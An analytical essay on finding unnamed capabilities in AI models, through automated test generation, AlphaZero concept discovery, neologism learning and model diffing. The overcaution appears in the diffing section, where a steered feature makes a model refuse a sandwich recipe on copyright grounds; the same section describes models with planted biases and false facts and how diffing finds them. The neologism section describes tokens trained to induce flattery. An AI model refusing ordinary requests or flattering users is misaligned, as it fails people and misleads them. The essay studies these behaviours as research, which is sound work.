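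A more detailed list of abilities is possible, but it needs more questions. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) named 35 mathematical abilities and estimated them for 41 models. The estimates were often unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

These methods start from a list of skills, so they can't name one that isn't on it, but their wrong predictions might point to one. If a model kept succeeding on a group of questions that it should have failed given its ratings, a researcher could ask what those questions had in common. Zhou and colleagues say that finding further relevant features could remove some of the unpredictability. Unexpected successes also come from lucky guesses, memorised answers and marking errors, so a single one would be very weak evidence of an unlisted skill.

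### Testing a new name

Researchers who name patterns can make two mistakes. They may give a new name to an old ability, which psychologists call the jangle fallacy. "Truesight", for example, is partly a new name for authorship attribution. They may also use one name for two different abilities, which is the jingle fallacy. "Reasoning" is often used this way. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarises Zhou and colleagues' work, the same model can score above 90% on one test of reasoning and below 15% on another that demands more.

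A useful check is whether the new measure predicts results that existing measures don't. Suppose researchers want to predict how well models can find the people behind anonymous accounts. They already have a general capability score and are considering a new test of author recognition. Write $r_{yo}$ for the correlation between the outcome and the old score, $r_{yn}$ for the correlation between the outcome and the new test, and $r_{on}$ for the correlation between the old score and the new test. Adding the new test to the old score increases the share of variance they explain by

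$$\frac{(r_{yn}-r_{yo}\,r_{on})^2}{1-r_{on}^2}$$

The old score might have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and the new test a correlation of 0.5. The old score alone then explains 36% of the variance in the outcome. If the two tests correlate at 0.8, adding the new one explains only 0.1 percentage points more. If they correlate at 0.2, it explains 15 points more. The new test's correlation with the outcome is the same in both cases, but the test only measures something the researchers were missing in the second case.

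Even then, the improvement might come from measuring the same ability more accurately, since two noisy tests of an ability usually predict better than one. Researchers should therefore measure the known ability well before they conclude that they have found a new one.

Some psychologists measure emotional intelligence with problems, such as identifying the emotion in a face, while others ask people to rate themselves in a questionnaire. The two kinds of score are only weakly related, so treating them as measures of the same thing because they share a name is partly a jingle fallacy.

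The questionnaires mostly measured familiar traits under a new name. When Dana Joseph and colleagues pooled the research in 2015, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. But the correlation fell to about zero after they allowed for other measures, including intelligence, personality and people's confidence in their own abilities. The problem-based tests did a little better. In 2020, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues found that these tests explained about 2% of the variation in students' academic performance beyond what intelligence and personality explained. That small gain is some reason to treat the ability as separate.

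Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten language models three psychological tests they had adapted: puzzles about patterns in a grid, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, so it mostly measured what those benchmarks already did.

The picture version of the grid puzzles, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, the test of unfamiliar puzzle rules. A useful new measure should show this pattern, but only six models had scores on both tests, so the true correlation with ARC-AGI-2 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The researchers also paired each of their other two tests with an outside benchmark that made similar demands, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

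The predictive test also depends on which results researchers try to predict. In Zhou and colleagues' forecasts, the rating for understanding other minds (theory of mind) contributed least. But they also found that most of the benchmarks didn't require theory of mind, so this doesn't show that the ability is unimportant. A test of author recognition would look just as useless if researchers tried to predict only mathematics scores.

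## Models that invent tests for other models

Factor analysis can't reveal a skill that none of the tests requires, so evaluators need tests from people with many different ideas. BIG-bench, a 2022 benchmark, was a large attempt to collect them. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions, on subjects from childhood development to film recommendations. Anyone could submit a task. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the organisers reviewed submissions on ten criteria and accepted small tasks so that specialists could contribute without hiring people to label data.

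The organisers wanted tasks they believed the models of the time couldn't do. On a scale where human experts would score close to 100, the best models averaged less than 20. GPT-4 later did at least as well as people on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the subset the Oxford thesis analysed. But the 450 authors can't come together again to write harder tasks for each new model.

### The loop

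Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave the job of inventing tasks to a language model. They call this model the "scientist" and the model it tests the "subject". One model can play both parts. Each round has five steps:

1. **Archive.** A program stores all the tasks accepted so far. At the start it holds only trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!".
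2. **Proposal.** The scientist receives one earlier task in full, summaries of some others, and a request for something new that might reveal a surprising ability or failure. It writes a short program containing two versions of a task, the instructions and a way to score the answers. It also has to name the capability that the task measures. It can revise the task up to five times after seeing how the subject did.
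3. **Novelty filter.** The program finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new" by comparison.
4. **Trial.** The subject attempts the task five times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
5. **Scoring.** Code checks answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest, such as short stories. The subject passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.

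Accepted tasks go into the archive, whether the subject passed or failed, and the next round begins.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. After 5,000 rounds the archive held 1,330 new tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents per new task, which is much cheaper than paying a person to write one. Lu and colleagues report about $0.10 a task, but that is the cost per round, and they kept only about one proposal in four.

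GPT-4o passed every task in the groups for recipes, legal texts and emotional conversations, but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because a judge can fault a wrong number more easily than a poor recipe.

### How far to trust the scores

Lu and colleagues asked people who had used chatbots to check a sample of the tasks. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's answers, and the automated scores agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines two proportions:

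$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of answers the automated scoring passed that people also passed. Recall, $R$, is the share of answers people passed that the automated scoring also passed. *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier version of the work, reported an F1 of 0.9.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers people thought were right. If it was 75%, a judge that passed every answer would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.86. Lu and colleagues describe some of their F1 scores as class-balanced, which would guard against this, but they don't explain how they calculated them.

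More worrying, people in the same study passed far fewer answers on tasks they rated as difficult, while the automated pass rate hardly changed. Either the automated scoring was too generous on hard tasks or the people were too strict. The people had at most two minutes and earned 25 cents for each task, so their verdicts on hard tasks aren't very reliable either. This matters because a surprising new ability would most likely show up on a hard task.

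### Checking the showpieces

To find the most interesting results, Lu and colleagues first asked the survey participants which ones surprised them. The participants chose about 37%, too many to be useful. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising were no better, so the researchers picked the highlights by hand. Several of these highlights don't hold up.

In one example of "surprising spatial reasoning", GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three flat views. The front view is a square with 4-unit sides, topped by a triangle 3 units high. The side view is a rectangle with a triangular top, 5 units tall in total. The object would be $4+3=7$ units tall according to the front view but 5 according to the side view, so on the natural reading no such object exists.

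GPT-4o, which had written the puzzle, did not detect this. Its solution described a square pyramid with a height of 3 units from base to apex but 5 units in total. Correcting the measurements would not make the answer right, because both views show upright walls and a pyramid has none. GPT-4o nevertheless judged the solution correct.

Lu and colleagues also highlight a logic puzzle about five neighbours, which they describe as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. The version they print has 15 clues, and its clues and answers are those of the well-known zebra puzzle, which *Life International* magazine published in 1962. They may have printed the wrong puzzle, but the printed one is not evidence of unexpected reasoning.

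Some of the printed answers seem to belong to other questions. When asked for a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, GPT-4o apparently replied with one in Ithkuil, another invented language. When asked to design a language for aliens called Resonants, who perceive by echolocation, it described the speech of "Chromavores". Both count as successes in the paper. Every task has two versions, so Lu and colleagues may have printed the instructions for one version with the answer to the other.

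The same mistake might explain one of the failures. GPT-4o was supposed to build a cipher from ten colour words but used ten animals instead. That would be a strange error in the colour task, but a good answer to a version about animals.

At least one of the failures is real. GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it got 10 instead of 12.

False successes become a bigger problem as real discoveries become rarer. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, studied loops in which a model generates candidates and a checker accepts some of them. If a share $M$ of the candidates are real discoveries and a share $U$ are invalid, and the checker accepts these at rates $r$ and $\delta$, the proportion of false ones among those it accepts is roughly

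$$\frac{\delta U}{rM+\delta U}$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 shows a remarkable new skill. If the judge flags 90% of the real cases and 5% of the others, about 98% of the flagged answers are false alarms. Somebody has to check every flagged answer by hand, and the examples above show that even a short list of favourites needs careful checking.

### The explorer and the explored

Lu and colleagues ran the loop with three pairs of models, each for 5,000 rounds. GPT-4o decided what was new in all three.

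| Scientist | Subject | New tasks | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker subject, Llama 3 8B, changed the number of new tasks by only 5%. The topics also stayed much the same, although Llama failed far more of the puzzles. With GPT-4o still as the subject, replacing the scientist with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the number of new tasks. The count therefore reflects the scientist as much as the subject.

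The number of groups is even less informative, because the clustering program needed at least 16 tasks to form a group, so a larger archive produces more groups. Many of Claude's tasks were also similar to one another. Nine of its 46 groups, with about 22% of the tasks, have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling.

Lu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o experiment three times on a smaller scale and got a similar spread of tasks each time. They take this as a sign that the loop produces a stable "capability signature" for a model. But a scientist model that tends to propose tasks on the same subjects would also produce a similar spread. The comparison with Claude suggests that the signature depends on both the scientist and the model being tested. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which makes sense as long as the scientists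 differ, because two models trained on similar text may well miss the same things.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Near the end of the main experiment, GPT-4o still judged about 20% of its proposals to be new. Lu and colleagues infer that they had not uncovered all of the model's capabilities. Statisticians have a method for this kind of question, the Good–Turing estimate. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts its history: I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre.

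Suppose a model proposes 20 tasks: six riddles, five recipes, four poems, two sudokus, a contract, a cipher and a chess problem. Three kinds of task have appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next proposal will be of a kind not yet seen is

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{proposals so far}}=\frac{3}{20}=15\%$$

This works because the next proposal should be new about as often as the 20 earlier ones would have been if each had come last. The contract, the cipher and the chess problem would each have been new, but any of the riddles would have been a repeat. The next proposal therefore has about a 3 in 20 chance of being new.

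The argument can be made exact. If kind $s$ has probability $p_s$ and the proposals are independent, the expected probability that the next one is of an unseen kind is

$$\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^N$$

after $N$ proposals. The expected value of the Good–Turing estimate is the same sum with $N-1$ in place of $N$, which makes almost no difference when $N$ is large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls the quantity being estimated the "missing mass".

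The missing mass is a probability, so it doesn't show how many kinds remain unseen. The 15% could belong to one fairly common kind or to a thousand rare ones. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of kinds in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* by extrapolating from how many items appear once, twice and so on. They repeatedly asked language models to list mathematical theorems. GPT-3.5 named 868 and GPT-4o named 702, but GPT-4o named more theorems that appeared rarely, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 against 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

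The same method gives totals of 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Claude could surely state more than 201 theorems, but it probably gave less varied answers, so the method seems to estimate what a model would eventually output in reply to one prompt.

#### What the 20% covers

Lu and colleagues' program discards repeated proposals without counting them, so nobody can calculate the Good–Turing estimate from the archive. But the share of recent proposals that were new is a direct estimate of much the same probability, the chance that the next proposal will be new. Avestimehr and colleagues describe an estimator of this kind. If 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, another 1,000 rounds should produce nearly 200 more tasks.

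This doesn't mean that 20% of GPT-4o's skills were still undiscovered. The proposals were not independent, since the scientist saw earlier tasks and had instructions to avoid them. The novelty filter also counted differences in subject and difficulty, so a task could count as new without requiring a new skill. For example, people can always think of another subject for a poem, so the share of new poems might never fall to zero.

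The estimate also covers only what this scientist might propose. If a scientist proposes a test for some skill with probability $q$ in each round, the chance of at least one such test in 5,000 rounds is

$$1-(1-q)^{5000}$$

This is over 99% when $q$ is one in a thousand, but 0.5% when $q$ is one in a million. The rarer test also adds only a millionth to the missing mass, so its absence has no visible effect on the estimate. If $q$ is zero, the test will never appear, however many rounds are run.

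Avestimehr and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call the exploration barrier. A loop that never gains the ability to generate new kinds of candidate can discover only what it could generate at the start. Language models give almost any text some probability, however small, so in practice the limit is what a model will propose within the available budget. People can widen the range of proposals by suggesting where to look or by using a different model as the scientist. For example, Claude proposed tasks about alien languages and synesthesia that GPT-4o had not come up with in 5,000 rounds.

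### A new skill, or a new task?

All 25 groups of tasks from the main experiment test kinds of skill that already had names, such as poetry, humour, game design and debugging code. Claude's tasks look stranger, but most combine familiar subjects, such as ecology and differential equations, as the sceptic would expect.

The loop makes an unnamed skill hard to find because the scientist has to name a capability before it runs the test. A task could still reveal another skill by accident, as when GPT-4's base model named the author of a draft it was supposed to continue. But the program scores only what the scientist asked for. If GPT-4o had added an author's name to the end of a story, the judge would probably have ignored it or marked the story down.

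The loop would also have struggled to test author recognition on purpose. The scientist can't download anything or open files, so it would have to write out well-known passages from memory instead of using the private or recent texts that Desai and colleagues used.

The loop also uses the same prompt format every time. The subject always writes out its reasoning before answering, which is sensible for GPT-4o. But a loop that always required immediate answers would have missed GPT-3's ability to reason step by step, as OpenAI's own tests did.

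Lu and colleagues say that Llama 3 8B's failures were real discoveries for GPT-4o, whose training data ended before Llama 3's release, but they acknowledge that people already knew small models fail in these ways. The result is useful to developers who want a quick profile of a new model, but it is much weaker evidence that the loop can find what human evaluators have overlooked.

### Choosing tests from a fixed list

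Testing thousands of capabilities takes a lot of compute, even if each test takes little. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, a method that aims to reduce the number of tests. OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, then wrote 8,529 problems with solutions and checked the solutions itself.

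The researchers inspected 180 of the problems by hand and found that 172 had correct solutions. The model o4-mini wrongly rejected 14 of these and caught seven of the eight incorrect solutions. These results are better than those for the showcased examples above, probably because mathematical answers are easier to check than descriptions of imaginary objects. The researchers also found that many of the problems for a given capability were too similar.

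ACE saves money by predicting scores. A program turns the description of each capability into a point on a map, with similar descriptions close together. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the score at untested points from the scores nearby, along with its uncertainty. In the simplest case, with one tested neighbour whose score has a correlation of $\rho$ with the unknown one, the share of the original variance that remains is

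$$1-\rho^2$$

A close neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, while a distant one with a correlation of 0.2 leaves 96%. ACE therefore first tests either the capability far from its neighbours or the one that would most reduce uncertainty across the whole map.

ACE is a good way to measure known capabilities on a limited budget. It assumes that a model will have similar scores on similar capabilities, and an unexpected skill is one that breaks this pattern. If a model excelled at one capability but failed at all the similar ones, ACE might predict a failure there and use its budget to test other capabilities instead.

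Afkanpour and colleagues designed ACE to eventually add capabilities as it runs, but in their experiments the list of 78 capabilities was fixed. To add one, the program would have to pick an empty point on the map and turn it back into a description, a step they left for future work. Any capability added this way would still have to be one that a language model could describe.

### Successors in 2026

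Researchers continue to automate test writing, although *EvalBuilder* (October 2026) still calls the use of language models for this "relatively underexplored". Most of the new methods try to make tests harder or find more failures. In *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write scientific tasks, other agents attempt them, and the first group revises the tasks to remove shortcuts. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for groups of related failures, using test cases with answers that a program can verify. Verifiable answers address the problem of the impossible object, but the method searches only for weaknesses. Other researchers build auditor agents that test how a model behaves.

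*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is the closest successor to Lu and colleagues' loop. The method changes the models as well as the tasks. It creates new models by blending the parameters of existing ones and adding small random changes, while a scientist model writes new tasks and makes them harder or easier depending on how many models pass.

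The program represents each model as a list of passes and failures, and favours models whose lists differ from those of better models. It can therefore keep a model for being unusual without anyone naming what the model is good at. One of the resulting models answered chemistry questions that none of the others could.

The researchers counted a question as solved if any model in a group of eight got it right. Compared with asking one ordinary model eight times, this improved results by only about 2% on average. In one example, which the researchers present as a new capability, an evolved model solved a physics problem that the ordinary models had failed. Dai and colleagues point out that most of the ordinary models' answers had exceeded the length limit. The evolved model may have done better because it kept its answer short.

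Three expert reviewers compared 47 of the invented tasks with 49 from standard benchmarks.

| Reviewers' judgment | Invented tasks | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike standard benchmarks | 69% | 10% |
| Creative | 38% | 6% |

These are better grounds than a language model's opinion for calling the tasks new, but the sample is small, and an unusual task doesn't necessarily require an unusual skill. The researchers also acknowledge that using the same scientist throughout limited what they could explore, and they suggest letting the evolved models write the tasks.

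*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a way to test tool-using agents that relies less on the scientist's imagination. These agents complete tasks using tools such as programs for searching or booking. The method samples possible sequences of tools and builds tasks around them. Ten tools and four steps give $10^4=10{,}000$ sequences. Many make no sense, but some of the others may be combinations that nobody would have thought to test. The method works only when evaluators can list the basic steps in advance, and nobody has such a list for what a model can infer from a page of text.

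## Concepts without human names in AlphaZero and language models

Lu and colleagues' loop had to name a capability before testing for it. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, first finding a pattern inside a model that affects its behavior and then trying to work out what the pattern means. The fullest example comes from chess, where programs have long played better than people.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside it for ideas that human players use and found many, but this search was limited to ideas people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that were new to human players.

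### From a line of play to a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search program that explores how the game might continue. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. At each move, the network's artificial neurons take certain values. Write $z_t^+$ for these values at move $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for the values at the same point in an inferior line. Schut and colleagues look for a set of weights $v$, one for each neuron, that gives the preferred line the higher total throughout:

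$$v\cdot z_t^+\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every move } t$$

Of all the weights that satisfy this, they take those with the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most neurons with a weight of zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require some minimum gap.)

Here is a made-up network with three neurons:

| | Preferred line | Inferior line |
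|---|---|---|
| First move | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Second move | 0.3, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 |

After one move, either a high value on the first neuron or a low value on the second could mark the preferred line. The second move rules out the first neuron, so the simplest weights that fit are $(0,-1,0)$. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 neurons, so they compared each preferred line with several inferior ones to narrow down the possible weights.

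The weights define a direction in the network's internal activity, which Schut and colleagues treated as a candidate concept. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was only 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one.

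### Two filters

Most candidates were useless or familiar. The first filter kept a direction only if another network could learn something from it. Schut and colleagues collected further positions in which the direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to copy the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

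Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students learned the concept more slowly than those trained on positions chosen to teach it. But the students trained on the chosen positions also improved more on random positions, so part of their advantage may have come from those positions being better for teaching the game in general.

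The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's own games, and then from the main patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept the direction if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, no matter how many patterns they used. Passing this filter shows that an idea is less typical of human games than of AlphaZero's, but a human may still have had it.

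The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidate directions, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, about 175 out of 10,000 directions would pass both.

### A bishop's detour

In one position, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster who saw it moved the bishop to the square e3, which follows the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

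But the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together count as six. In return White gets a better long-term position but no immediate attack. White stands better after the sacrifice because Black's pawn is on h6, and would be losing if the pawn had stayed on h7.

A second position that illustrates the same concept looks quite different. White prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king, which players usually avoid because it exposes the king. Schut and colleagues say that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They linked the concept to known ones, such as controlling more space, but did not name it.

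### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each player was given three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each round had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody described the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

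| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks wrong, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The gain may still be more than luck. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

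The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. There were so few puzzles, randomly assigned to rounds, that the second set may have been easier by chance. The players may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players this strong already look for such moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The study made a comparison of this kind only for the student networks.

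The trial is weak evidence that the grandmasters learned particular concepts. The first round alone is more convincing because it involved no teaching. World champions found only a quarter of these moves, and one called an idea useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues agree that the elements of the bishop concept were known separately, which fits the sceptic's view that unnamed skills are mixtures of familiar ones. Yet the one grandmaster who tried that concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards. AlphaZero's Elo rating would not have revealed the concept, because a rating measures how well a program plays, not which ideas it uses.

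### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people need to coin words for concepts that have no human name. They cite the 37th move of a 2016 game of Go, which surprised expert observers and helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The general idea behind the move is still unclear.

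They also worry about confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment$_M$" (M for machine), would remind researchers that what the neuron responds to might differ from the human concept.

A good word must also be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. Words that stay in everyday use, such as "doomscroll", meet both requirements. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but explains little, while "AlphaZero is willing to sacrifice material" is too vague to predict a move.

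Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen as systems surpass people. They are answering the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts, which they say may have looked true while models were catching up with us. A chess-playing network of grandmaster strength provides some evidence for their view. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers might hold unfamiliar concepts, or might store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

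Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always use a longer description instead of a new term. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to define a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form the word "houseboat".

I think this makes a good case that new words are convenient, but not that they are necessary. Schut and colleagues tried to teach their concepts with examples alone. New words also invite the jangle fallacy, in which people mistake an old ability for a new one because it has a new name. But the history of "facial vision" supports the worry about familiar labels, since an invented word would not have directed researchers to the face.

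### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to coin such words. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a token for the new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjusted only its embedding until the model gave the kind of answer they wanted, using 2,100 training examples for each word.

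Next they asked the model what the word meant. It had never seen a definition, and its explanation might have been invented, like its reports about its other internal states. So the researchers replaced the word with the explanation and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that the replacement closes:

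$$\frac{\text{result}-\text{ordinary answers}}{\text{training examples}-\text{ordinary answers}}$$

| What the word should produce | New word | Full description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
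| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples. To get the full descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn the replies into one instruction.

The descriptions did well on average, but a high score doesn't prove that a description is accurate. The one for wrong answers is an instruction for the model to produce random words, random strings of characters and spelling mistakes. That makes answers wrong, but it isn't the same as answering a question incorrectly.

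The synonyms have another problem. Each new word started as a copy of an ordinary one, and the word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single". When asked for synonyms of this new word, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", so it seems to have described the starting word instead of what the new word had come to mean.

In an informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people don't use the word that way. Asking for "a record answer" did not shorten Gemma's replies, so not every odd request has this effect.

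In all these experiments the researchers chose the concept first, so they were testing whether a model can define a word, not discovering unnamed concepts. They came closer with a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property that is hard to describe. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. But the rate was 72% with a word trained to produce short answers, so much of what Gemma learned may have been to keep its answers short.

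### Comparing two models

People need examples of a concept to create a new word for it, and nobody has examples of an unnamed skill. Comparing two models can show where to look. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens such comparisons to the programs that show software developers which lines of code have changed.

The sparse autoencoders in Gwern's proposal break one model's internal activity into features. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, using a single list of features. Each feature $i$ has one vector for model A and another for model B, and their lengths show how much each model uses it:

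$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that only A has it.

Some of these differences are false. Many crosscoders use a training penalty on vector length. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), this penalty can shrink a feature's vector for one model to zero even though the feature helps describe that model, so the feature looks exclusive to the other model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features also tend to activate very often and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

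Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with part of this by reserving some features for each model from the start. In simulated data, where they knew the real differences, this method usually found more of them but also more false ones. They then compared two pairs of real models built by different companies. They strengthened or weakened a feature while the model was writing to see what it did.

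Researchers found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model. Strengthening it turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They expected political features like these because of earlier research.

The unexpected feature was in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and it controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright. When the feature was weakened, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up. So the feature controls a tendency to refuse rather than a capability, since it doesn't change how much the model has memorised.

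The results also vary between runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five versions of the Llama–Qwen comparison, and the American one in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method for listing things to check. They also warn that a feature found only in Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept, because Llama may represent it differently.

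#### Cheaper comparisons

Crosscoders may not be the best tool for comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained only on the difference between the two models' activity, found many more features specific to the chat model. Researchers still have to work out whether the further training created a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a method that changes the model and the text separately, then together. Only the features that appear with both changes probably come from the training.

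In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' outputs rather than their internal activity. They run both models on ordinary web text, record the score each gives to every possible next token, and count which tokens' scores the extra training raised most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text.

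One test model had learned false facts about cake baking and computer code. The method separated the two subjects and also produced a group of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. On models with planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases without anyone saying what to look for.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses the same kind of difference to make rare behaviour common. It adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the change in each token's score to the new score:

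$$\text{amplified}=\text{after}+\alpha\,(\text{after}-\text{before})$$

If training raises the odds that a model picks a harmful word over a harmless one from one in a million to one in 10,000, few tests would detect the change. Amplifying the change with $\alpha=1$ raises the odds to one in 100. Amplification could help evaluators draw out an ability without knowing what it is, as long as the training changed it. Kocher and colleagues point out that strong amplification can make the text incoherent before the behaviour appears.

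Researchers can also simply compare what two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 requests from real users and had a language model describe how their answers differed. This worked about as well as a method using a sparse autoencoder. Both methods found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

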